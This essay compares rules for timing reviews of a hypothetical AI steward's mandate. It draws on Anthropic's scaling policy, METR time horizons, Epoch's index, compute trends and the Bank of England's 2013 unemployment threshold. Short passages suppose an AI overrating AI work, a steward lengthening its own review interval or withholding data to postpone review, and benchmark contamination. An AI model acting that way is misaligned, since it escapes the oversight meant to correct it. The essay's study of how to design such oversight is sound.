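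A more recent lapse lasted much longer. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that its classifiers, which automatically screen for dangerous uses, had a gap for eleven months before the company noticed. That is nearly twice the longest interval in any version of its policy.

Anthropic also dropped a rule about lead time. The 2023 policy called for a buffer, meaning that tests should flag a model while it was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from a dangerous level. A model slightly further away than that would not be flagged, and its next test would come after a fourfold increase, when another 1.5-fold increase would take it to the dangerous level. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, the developer would then have about eight weeks to complete the tests and strengthen its safeguards.

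Google DeepMind left a smaller safety margin. It tested at every sixfold increase in compute and wanted alarms that it was confident would go off before a model came within a sixfold increase of the critical level. In the worst case, a model could set off no alarm at one test and be almost at the critical level by the next.

In its self-review, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. It dropped the requirement because the science of evaluations was not mature enough for confident predictions about how large a buffer should be. The same uncertainty weakened the case for the fourfold multiple, because nobody can calculate how much growth to allow between tests without knowing how far a model is from danger when a test first signals a warning.

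Similar doubts grew over the next two years. In February 2026, two weeks before version 3 took effect, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automated AI research, and that ruling it out required more subjective judgements than it would like. *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports*, an article on version 3, lists uncertainty about when systems cross such thresholds as one of the lessons behind the rewrite. Anthropic's other main argument for the rewrite was that the world might become less safe if it paused while less careful developers carried on.

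### A threshold met by expectation

Version 3 still contains a threshold for automated research. Anthropic's models would cross it if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. They would also cross it if the pace of AI progress doubled, provided that automation plausibly caused much of the doubling and further acceleration seemed likely. In April 2026, Anthropic revised the definition to clarify that the pace of progress had to double, not the productivity of researchers. On 8 July, it revised the definition again to exclude a case in which AI sped up research but other factors kept overall progress constant or slowing. Anthropic conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

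It uses effective compute to illustrate a doubling in the pace of progress. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold. At double that pace, it would grow 81-fold in a year, and a re-evaluation triggered by each fourfold increase would come due every 3.8 months instead of every 7.6.

METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on the company's own index of benchmark results, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in compute had not caused it. A trigger based on raw compute would therefore have missed the change. In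 Anthropic's example, raw compute triples each year, so a trigger set at a fourfold increase fires every 15 months whether or not algorithms improve faster.

An estimate of 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 cannot settle whether progress has doubled. The margin was even narrower in the dispute over Anthropic's models of 15 July. The public version of the August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner's newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, though it agrees that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had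 not crossed it.

On 10 November Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It based the finding on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. In a version of the filing from eight days earlier, it admitted that it had previously recognised a significant acceleration only after it had occurred.

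The policy allows expected progress to count, which gives a company more lead time. Benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waited for proof of a doubling would decide late. But outsiders can check an expectation only if they can see the forecasts behind it. As Zinner notes, the filing does not identify the future models or state how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them. In a review of a steward's mandate, a forecast made by the steward itself would be especially hard to check.

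Outside review can also arrive slowly under this timetable. Since July 2026 a Risk Report may describe Anthropic's models as they stood up to 30 days before publication, so that staff need not add recent changes at short notice. The August report described the models as of 15 July and appeared 30 days later. METR published its review 83 days after that, when the report's description of the models was 113 days old.

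### Whose compute a steward's mandate would count

A developer's rule applies to the model the developer is building. Review of a mandate could depend on the compute of the steward, of its successor or of the world, and each choice would give a different review date.

The steward's training compute might never change after its appointment, so a trigger based on it might never fire. But people could run the steward on ten times as many chips, which would let it work on far more matters at once. A compute trigger would therefore also have to count the compute the steward runs on. If the steward improved its own algorithms too, its effective compute would grow without any new chips.

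The developers' rules suit a successor better. People could require a review before anyone begins a training run that would exceed four times the steward's effective compute. The review would take place before the new system existed, while it was still easy to cancel. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed something similar for AI companies in a post of 30 November 2026. Companies would have to assess the risks before they trained a new frontier model or used one internally, and regulators could block either step. For a steward, an independent body would have to count the successor's compute.

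The world's compute matters because a steward that protects people from dangerous AI has to stay more capable than that AI. If the effective compute of the leading models elsewhere grew fifteenfold a year, a rule requiring a review after each fourfold increase would lead to one about every six months, even if the steward itself had not changed. But nobody has a complete count of the world's compute, and Goertzel and Pitt expected secret AI projects to be nearly impossible to monitor. Of these measures, the successor's compute is the best trigger, and reviewers could examine the steward's reach and its rivals' progress on fixed dates.

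Verification would be hard in every case. Inspectors can count chips and measure electricity, but they need the developer's own experiments to estimate the gain from algorithms. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic's experiments. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the public its main conclusions without most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic used its right to redact. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

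That argument could be even stronger for a steward, since details of its algorithms might help someone build a rival. A mandate could let inspectors see everything and publish only their conclusions, but the public would have to trust them. METR could at least disclose, under its agreement with Anthropic, that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them.

Inspectors who could count only chips would miss the growth that comes from better algorithms. If raw compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, the total grows fifteenfold, and raw compute accounts for 59% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. In Anthropic's example, raw compute accounts for half of the growth in a normal year, and for a quarter if progress doubles through algorithms alone. In the random-drift model, a trigger does worse than a fixed schedule if its indicator shows less than 58%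 of the gap. That model is only a rough guide here, because compute grows more steadily than a random drift. Drafters who knew that algorithms improved threefold a year could also compensate by setting the threshold for raw compute at 2.3 times instead of four. The review would still come late if algorithms sped up, as Anthropic's did.

### Tests by the developer, renewal by the governed

When one of these rules takes effect, a developer tests its own product. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, and they usually then inform the board. Once a model crosses the automated-research threshold, the company commits to pursue the goals in its own safety roadmap, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. It also commits to an outside review of any Risk Report on such a model if the public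 version omits important information. Anthropic did not need anyone's permission to continue. In November it postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards, but Amodei described that as voluntary.

In a review of a steward's mandate, the people it governed would decide whether it kept its authority. Most of them would have far less technical knowledge than Anthropic's testers, who had found three months too short. They would also have less room for delay, because a developer that tests a model late can often still withdraw it, but people who reviewed a steward late might no longer be able to remove it. An unnecessary vote on who governs could also unsettle everyone who relies on the steward's decisions, whereas an unnecessary model test takes some staff time.

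The system under review can still contribute. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of the risk that its models are misaligned.

A steward should have no power over the review rule, however. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy in less than three years, five of them between February and July 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Some revisions corrected faults, and a mandate that nobody could amend would keep its faults for the whole term. But a steward could find good reasons to double the interval between its reviews. Drafters could require a larger majority to lengthen the interval than to shorten it.

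## Capability jumps: four review rules applied to AI progress since February 2025

Compute is only one of the indicators that could set the time of a review, and the record of AI progress since early 2025 is detailed enough to compare several. Suppose a parliament last reviewed a steward's mandate at the end of February 2025. It could have used any of these rules to set the next review:

- a yearly date;
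- a fourfold rise in the longest time horizon that METR has measured, where a time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate (here 50%);
- a rise of 15 points in the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests;
- a fourfold rise in the compute of the largest known training run.

The exercise is hypothetical because no steward exists, so it uses the leading AI models to represent change in AI generally. The organisations that publish these measures did not design them as triggers. Each review resets the baseline to the level reached, and the dates are the models' release dates.

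| Rule | Level in February 2025 | Threshold | First review due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly date | – | 12 months | February 2026 | Next review due in February 2027 |
| Time horizon | 60 minutes | 4 hours | November 2025 | Next threshold, 21 hours, is above the 16-hour limit of the tests used until November |
| Epoch's index | 142.7 | 157.7 | March 2026 | Next threshold is 173.6; the best model scored 167 in September |
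| Training compute | 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations | 1.8 × 10²⁷ operations | None, on public estimates | Largest public estimate is about 5 × 10²⁶ |

A parliament that held its review at whichever point came first would have met in November 2025, three months before the yearly date. One that relied on training compute would not have met yet. The results differ partly because of the size of the steps and partly because of what each indicator leaves out.

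### METR's time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The current method, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, starts with people. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and averages the times of those who succeed. The AI model then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to the results. One way to write it is:

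p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, because p is one half when t equals h. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a person two hours, which the AI usually finishes several times faster. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can score them.

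Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes in METR's January 2026 table. OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 214 minutes in August 2025, just short of the four-hour threshold. Claude Opus 4.5 passed the threshold on 24 November with 320 minutes. METR added that model to its tracker on 19 December, so the parliament would have learned of the crossing 25 days late.

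Changes in METR's method could have moved the date further. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of its 33 models with a larger set of tasks, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 137 minutes to 214. If the parliament had chosen a threefold rise instead of a fourfold one, it would have seen no crossing in August 2025 and learned five months later that there had been one.

In March METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a statistical adjustment that restrains extreme estimates. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut would leave Claude Opus 4.5 at 256 minutes, 16 minutes above the threshold. The November review would still be triggered, but a mandate should state whether a later correction can cancel a review or bring one forward.

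### Above 16 hours

After the November review, the next threshold would be four times 320 minutes, or about 21 hours, which METR's tasks could not measure. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks the model fails. The tasks behind its original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, according to a progress report from METR (2026).

The shortage was obvious by February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The new model was slightly worse than Claude Opus 4.5 if the true value was at the bottom of that range, but if it was at the top, the model was about 12 times better and a review had been due since the day of its release. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos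 Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June it published three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, none of which it considered robust.

If the parliament had extrapolated from the trend instead, the predicted date would have depended on which trend it used. If horizons double every 89 days, as they had since 2024 in METR's January table, the model that passed 21 hours would have appeared in May 2026. A doubling time of four months gives July 2026, and the seven months in METR's founding paper gives January 2027. Extrapolation also defeats the purpose of a trigger, which is to catch departures from the trend.

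METR updated its tests on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new set includes far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The parliament would need Claude Opus 4.5's results on the same tasks before applying the fourfold rule to the new figures. Such results are not always obtainable. METR re-estimated so few models in January partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others.

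Longer tasks are also expensive to prepare. The two thresholds after 21 hours would be 85 hours and 341 hours. At $150 an hour, a rate METR has assumed for human research work, one person's attempt at a 341-hour task would cost about $51,000 and take eight and a half working weeks. METR needs several attempts at each of many tasks, and each threshold would cost about four times as much to measure as the one before.

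METR has proposed a measure that does not need ever longer tasks. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes this "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI is better value. METR tried the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Six AI models, each allowed up to $10,000 a run, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. A mandate could track this figure for a long time because it does not require a fixed list of tasks. But it depends on an estimate of human costs, which METR called very uncertain, and on people continuing to compete. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, so the remaining improvements may be weak evidence about research in general.

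### What a fourfold rise means

A rule based on multiples works best if a fourfold rise is about equally significant wherever it starts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. An improvement from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. This hardly affects the parliament, which started at 60 minutes, because difficulty in that range rises steadily with each doubling. A mandate that started at 5 minutes could have triggered a review after very little real progress.

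Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's human sample is too small and biased to support its conclusions. The criticism matters less for a multiple of an earlier time horizon than for an absolute number of hours. If METR's contractors took twice as long as typical experts on every task, both horizons would be doubled and their ratio would not change. The ratio would be wrong only if the bias differed between short and long tasks, which is possible because METR excludes failed attempts and people are more likely to fail at long tasks.

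Witkin's other objection, that the tasks are unrealistic, is harder to answer. METR accepts that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and that AI does worse on messier ones. A steward would have to weigh conflicting interests, a task in which no computer can mark the answer right or wrong. If the time horizon rose, the steward's reviewers might still learn little about whether it had become better at this.

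### Epoch's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index tries to avoid depending on any one set of tasks. Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and Epoch AI's *Overview* explains that the index combines 41 benchmarks. The statistics come from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. In its simplest form, the model is:

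p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here p is the expected score of an AI model with capability C on a benchmark with difficulty D, and α sets how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Epoch estimates these values together, using models tested on more than one benchmark to connect the easy benchmarks with the hard ones. When models score near the maximum on an old benchmark, Epoch can add a harder one without starting a new scale. This is useful because Epoch has found that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the leading models' scores are too close to the maximum to separate them.

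The units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum. When Epoch launched the index, Epoch AI noted, a gain of five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. Fifteen points would then be three doublings, or an eightfold rise, so the parliament's index rule demanded a much larger change than its fourfold time-horizon rule. The scores published by Epoch AI show how the choice of step would have changed the date:

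| Rise from 142.7 | Threshold | Reached |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 147.7 | August 2025 |
| 10 points | 152.7 | November 2025 |
| 15 points | 157.7 | March 2026 |
| 20 points | 162.7 | September 2026 |

Ten points on Epoch's index is equivalent to a fourfold rise in METR's time horizon. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro crossed the ten-point threshold on 18 November 2025, six days before Claude Opus 4.5 crossed METR's fourfold threshold. The gap of more than three months between the two rules in the first table therefore comes mainly from their different step sizes. The close agreement here is partly luck, because Claude Opus 4.5 scored almost exactly the same as GPT-5 on Epoch's index, even though METR gave it a time horizon 50% longer.

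The 15-point rule also hardly differs from a calendar. Since September 2024 the index has risen by about 14 points a year in a nearly straight line, so a 15-point rise takes 13 months. The rule would have an advantage over a calendar if the pace changed. Before April 2024 the index rose by about 8 points a year, according to Epoch AI, and at that pace the parliament would have waited almost two years to meet. If the current pace doubled, the parliament would meet after six and a half months.

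### Errors and revisions near a threshold

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro triggered the review on 5 March 2026 with a score of 158.6. Epoch's 90% interval for that score runs from 156.1 to 161.2, so the model may not have reached the 157.7 threshold. A parliament that waited until the lower end of a model's 90% interval passed the threshold would have had less risk of a false alarm, but it would have lost seven weeks of lead time and met only after the release of GPT-5.5 Pro.

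Claude Fable 5 missed the 20-point threshold by 0.2 points in June 2026, and no model reached it until September. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 was more than six points wide, so a difference far too small to be meaningful caused the three-month delay.

Epoch also recalculates old scores as new results arrive, and has published the February 2025 baseline, OpenAI o1's score, as both 142.3 and 142.7. If the parliament had written the lower figure into the mandate and added 20, the threshold would have been 162.3, and Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5 would have triggered a review in June. To avoid this, the parliament should define the threshold as the difference between two models' scores in the same edition of the index.

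Epoch AI's *Our latest work* records a larger revision on 4 November 2026, when Epoch moved the index to a new statistical model. The Manifold prediction market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* already had rules for such changes. It counts the most recent official scores after any revision, and whoever settles the question may adjust them if their meaning changes. A mandate needs a similar clause, but one that has a body independent of the steward make the adjustment.

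A more basic doubt is whether equal rises in score reflect equal gains in capability. Epoch says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, denies that any existing measure of AI capability has equal units in the way that a thermometer does. If he is right, nobody can know whether successive 15-point reviews follow equal amounts of change. A threshold can still be useful, because the parliament only needs to agree that a model well above it deserves a fresh look. But the parliament should choose each new threshold by considering what AI at that level could do, rather than automatically adding 15 points.

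### Training compute

The compute rule's threshold is about 1.8 × 10²⁷ operations, four times the estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ used to train Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025. In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, only 9% more than Grok 3. But Epoch also estimated that the compute used to train frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a model would have crossed the threshold around the end of 2025.

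The parliament could not tell whether the largest training runs had grown much more slowly than before or developers had disclosed too little for anyone to estimate them. The rule triggers no review in either case, because there are no public estimates for the leading closed models of 2026.

Full disclosure of training compute would not solve the problem of using it as an indicator. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, released a little over five months earlier. OpenAI had found that it could gain more by extending post-training, the further training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. GPT-5 still scored 150 on Epoch's index, against 137.6 for GPT-4.5, a gain equal to about ten months' progress at the recent pace. In the random-drift model, an indicator that misses this much of the change does worse than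 a fixed date.

GPT-5 also broke a pattern that drafters might have relied on, in which each GPT model was about a hundred times larger than the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ operations of initial training to continue the pattern. Even that would have been only a little over half the compute needed to trigger the parliament's review.

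These figures cover only a model's final training run. If experiments are included, Epoch thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A mandate could therefore tie reviews to a developer's total compute, or to its spending on compute. Epoch estimates that total compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, so a review after each fourfold increase would come every 12 months for Anthropic and every 15 for OpenAI. But much of that money pays for answering customers' requests, so a popular product could trigger a review even if the models had barely changed.

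### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

A parliament might prefer a single well-known test, such as ARC-AGI-3, to an index. ARC-AGI-3 tests AI systems in unfamiliar puzzle environments that they have to explore for themselves. People can solve all of them, but the best frontier models scored about 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026.

On 3 September 2026 the foundation gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra two scores: 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness (the software that connects a model to a test and manages its memory) and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing long contexts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* cites the higher figure as proof that the model has saturated the test, while noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports both. If a mandate required a review at 80%, OpenAI could say the review was due and a critic could dispute it.

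The standard harness allows a fair comparison with earlier models, so its score suits a rule about change. But a steward would work with the best tools available, so the higher score may be a better guide to what it could do. A mandate could require reviewers to measure change with a fixed harness and also to call a review if the model passes a danger level with any harness.

In either case, the test will not be a useful indicator for long. With OpenAI's features, GPT-6 Astra scored close to the maximum within six months of the launch, leaving little room to measure further improvement. A perfect score may also reflect familiarity with the questions. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on software. According to noze, the score fell to 39% on a benchmark rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities, which a model might have read about during training.

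### Measures of real work

An indicator based on real work might last longer than a test, because companies always have more work to do after a test has run out of difficult questions. It might also move at a very different speed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam examined OpenAI's data on tasks inside the company. From June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's models completed at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than expected from METR's trend. OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks.

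Employees may have hidden some of the progress by giving better models harder work. But independent trials also found a gap. Epoch tested six models on real tasks from its staff in November 2026, and none met its standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its index. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its employees considered none of the evaluations useful. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this task, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

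Anthropic's figures suggest much faster change. Its R&D Automation Index estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads", under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put that share at under 1% in February and 26% in August. The index is close to what MacAskill and Moorhouse wanted to measure with their trigger point of half of researchers' labour. If the share kept rising at the same rate, it would reach half in about February 2027, or by October 2026 if it followed an S-shaped curve, with the fastest growth in the middle.

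The two companies' figures could both be correct. Claude could lead a quarter of Anthropic's work, if that quarter were mostly programming with clear results, and still fail at open-ended tasks. Epoch AI found that the acceleration in AI progress since 2024 was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. Even so, a parliament that used OpenAI's data would probably meet much later than one that used Anthropic's.

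Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work. A high rating could impress investors, and a low one could postpone safety obligations, so an outsider cannot guess the direction of any bias. Nothing suggests that Anthropic manipulated the index, but models may overrate the contributions of models. In October 2026, David Owen and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI wrote that AI could not yet automate AI research but would claim that it could.

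A steward that rated its own share of public decisions would create the same problem. Independent auditors could check a random sample of decisions instead. With 400 decisions, they could estimate a share of 26% to within about four percentage points, provided they could see the records and tell who had really made each decision.

### What an indicator needs to outlast the systems it measures

At every review, before it sets the next threshold, the parliament should check that the indicator will still be able to measure it. In November 2025 the leading model's time horizon was 5.3 hours and METR's tests were reliable up to 16 hours, so they could reliably measure only a threefold rise. The parliament could have immediately commissioned longer tasks or switched to the 80% time horizon, which is much shorter and would have stayed within the tests' range for longer. METR finds that the 80% horizon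 follows a very similar trend.

When a new test replaces an old one, evaluators have to run the same models on both. Otherwise nobody can tell how much of a change in the score comes from the test. The parliament should therefore require developers to keep working copies of the models used as baselines. Epoch's index has lasted longer than individual benchmarks because it is designed to include models scored on more than one test, but it still needs new tests that the best models cannot yet pass.

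Even a steady supply of harder tests may not be enough to measure a superintelligent steward's capability. A time horizon expressed in human working time means little once no person can do the task, and people may be unable to mark the answers. Reviewers could still compare AI systems, for example by recording how often a new version of the steward beats the old one at tasks with a checkable result. They could also track the steward's physical or institutional reach, such as the number of chips it runs on or the share of treaties it verifies. Reach is different from capability, but measuring it doesn't require a human expert who can match the steward.

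Someone must also have a duty to take the measurements. METR says it skips some models because its capacity is limited. As of August 2026, its tracker had no time horizon for GPT-5.5, although the Pro version had led Epoch's index in April. A METR evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, which is quick enough for a parliament, but no law obliges METR to start one. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in their paper's title that "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly" and "are getting harder to measure". A mandate that depended on such work would have to provide funding and a deadline for it.

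Finally, a missing or unreliable reading should count as crossing the threshold. With that clause, the time-horizon rule would have triggered a second review in May 2026, when METR posted its warning about values above 16 hours. The compute rule would have triggered one after a stated period without a credible estimate for the leading models. Reviewers would sometimes find that little had changed. But a developer or steward could no longer postpone a review by withholding data, and anyone who wanted fewer reviews would have a reason to keep the indicator working.

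## Changes in society: the Bank of England's unemployment threshold

Drafters might tie reviews to changes in society, because a mandate concerns how people live under a steward, while time horizons, test scores and training compute measure what AI can do. The steward's abilities could double without changing anyone's job, income or dealings with the state. Courts, hospitals and tax offices could also hand it one task after another while its abilities stayed the same, until people lived under an arrangement they had never approved.

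Central banks have tried something similar. In August 2013 the Bank of England promised not to consider raising interest rates until unemployment fell to 7%. It expected this to take about three years, but it took about six months.

### What each indicator would miss

Social indicators have an advantage over technical ones, because voters can compare them with their own experience. They also tend to move later. By the time a steward's work shows up in the unemployment rate, many people have already lost their jobs, which leaves less lead time for a review. Each candidate also has its own blind spots:

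| Indicator | What it would miss | What could cause a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Who receives the gains, and services the steward provides free | A one-off event, or an early estimate that later proves wrong |
| Unemployment | People who have stopped looking for work | More people starting to look for work |
| Employment | People who keep their jobs but no longer decide anything | A large generation retiring |
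| Share of wealth held by the richest 1% | Power without ownership, including the steward's own | A stock-market boom |
| Share of public decisions made by AI | Officials who approve whatever the steward recommends | A wider definition of "decision" |

The Bank of England's *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013) compares several economic indicators on four criteria: whether the indicator is a good guide to the conditions that matter; how likely it is to mislead, given what is still unknown; whether the data are prompt, steady and final; and whether the public will understand it.

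Output growth was a poor indicator on the third question. Between 1993 and 2013, the first official estimates showed annual growth rising above 3% on four occasions, and statisticians revised two of these away within six months. In the revised data available in 2013, growth had risen above 3% on five occasions, none of which had appeared in the first estimates. A parliament that reviewed a mandate each time the first estimate passed 3% would therefore have met at the wrong times and missed all five occasions in the revised data.

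Wealth and power are harder to measure than output. Wealth surveys are slow to appear and tend to miss the richest households, and power has no agreed unit. A steward could also direct a large part of the economy without owning any of it.

Reliance on AI in public decisions is closest to what a mandate is about, but simply counting the decisions made by AI would be misleading. If an official signed every permit the steward recommended, the recorded share of decisions made by AI would be zero. Auditors could record how often officials reject a recommendation, although a low figure might only mean that the steward is usually right. A more direct test would be to have each office work without the steward for one week a year and measure the backlog. If the backlog grew from year to year, people would be losing the ability to take the work back.

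### The promise of August 2013

The Bank of England had held its main interest rate, Bank Rate, at 0.5% since 2009. By the summer of 2013 the economy was recovering, and the Bank worried that people would expect higher rates too soon and cut their spending. Its Monetary Policy Committee, which sets the rate, therefore announced that it did not intend to raise Bank Rate at least until unemployment had fallen to 7%, from the latest figure of 7.8%.

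The committee considered naming a date instead, which would have been easier to understand. But people would not have known how the committee would react to unexpected changes in the economy, and if it then changed the date, they might have thought it had broken its word. With a condition, people could work out how economic news affected the likely path of interest rates.

The committee chose unemployment because it was familiar and changed slowly, and its figures were rarely revised much. Bank staff estimated that the lowest sustainable rate over the next few years was about 6.5%, and the committee wanted to reconsider its policy before unemployment fell that far. It set the threshold at 7%, which Carney (2013), the Bank's governor, described to the chancellor as a "way station".

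The Bank's terms differ slightly from those used for mandates. It called 7% unemployment a "threshold" because reaching it would lead only to a reassessment. A "trigger" meant a level at which the Bank would raise rates automatically, and it refused to set one because, it said, no single indicator could summarise the economy. The equivalent in a mandate is a rule that requires a review at a certain level but leaves the result open.

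This case only partly resembles a mandate review. The committee already met every month to set Bank Rate, so the threshold limited what it would do at those meetings but did not affect when they took place.

### Two and a half years early

The Bank of England's *Inflation Report August 2013* (2013) gave unemployment about an even chance of falling to 7% by the third quarter of 2016. By November the Bank's projections implied that the rate would reach 7% in the third quarter of 2015, according to City AM's *Bank of England plays down faster fall in unemployment says Capital Economics*. Outside forecasters were no better. The Bank's *Minutes January 2014* (2014) record that respondents to a Reuters survey expected unemployment to reach 7% in February 2015.

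| Date of forecast | Forecaster | When unemployment would reach 7% |
|---|---|---|
| August 2013 | Bank of England | As likely after the third quarter of 2016 as before |
| November 2013 | Bank of England | Third quarter of 2015 |
| January 2014 | Respondents to the Reuters survey | February 2015 |
| February 2014 | Bank of England | By spring 2014 |

Unemployment averaged 6.9% in the three months to February 2014. When the Bank's committee met in January, that period had already begun, and the outside forecasters still thought the threshold was a year away.

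The main error concerned productivity, the amount each worker produces per hour. Productivity had been unusually weak since the financial crisis, and the Bank expected it to revive as demand recovered. Companies would then meet much of the new demand with their existing staff, so unemployment would fall slowly. Demand recovered and the economy grew by 1.9% in 2013, but productivity hardly improved, so companies hired more people. According to the Bank of England's *Inflation Report February 2014* (2014), almost half a million more people had found work since August 2013.

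Carney's letter shows why that was enough. If the labour force did not grow, cutting unemployment from 7.8% to 7% would take just over a quarter of a million jobs. He expected the labour force to grow over the next three years, which would raise the number to well over three-quarters of a million. The hiring came so quickly that the labour force had little time to grow.

The Bank had warned in its August report that unemployment could fall faster than projected if productivity rose only a little, and committee members disagreed about how strongly productivity would respond. Even so, the Bank expected in the same report that unemployment would stay above 7.5% for the rest of 2013, but it averaged 7.2% in the final quarter.

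Although the forecast was wrong, the threshold still triggered a review when one was needed. If the committee had instead promised to reconsider its policy in autumn 2016, the date its forecast suggested, the review would have come two and a half years late. Carney had defended the threshold on this ground, arguing that it would work whether or not productivity revived, because a weak revival would bring unemployment down sooner and the committee would then reconsider sooner.

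An indicator can still reach a threshold for different reasons. The Bank's August figures imply a labour force of about 32.2 million. If some 280,000 unemployed people had given up looking for work, unemployment would have fallen to 7% without any new jobs, because the official rate counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. The committee would have had the same reason to reassess its policy as if those people had found jobs, even though the economy would have been far worse.

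A mandate that relied on an unemployment threshold could miss a major change in society. Suppose a review is due if unemployment rises above 10%, and the steward automates a third of all jobs while paying everyone a generous income. Many people who lost their jobs might never look for another, so unemployment could stay at 5% through one of the largest social changes in history. The employment rate would fall, but it would also fall if a large generation retired. Drafters could use both rates, and require every triggered review to begin with an independent account of why the indicator moved.

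### After unemployment reached 7%

In February 2014, with unemployment at 7.1% and still just above the threshold, the committee reassessed the economy and concluded that interest rates could stay where they were. It estimated that the economy had spare capacity, meaning unused labour and equipment, worth 1% to 1.5% of GDP. About half of this was the gap between actual unemployment and the rate the economy could sustain. Most of the rest came from people who wanted to work longer hours.

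The committee then based its guidance on spare capacity. It would try to use up the slack over two to three years, and any rise in interest rates would be gradual. But in August it had rejected a very similar measure, the gap between actual and potential output, partly because nobody can observe it and the public would struggle to understand it. *Carney incorporates spare capacity into forward guidance* (Johnstone, 2014) reported analysts' warnings that the policy had become confusing.

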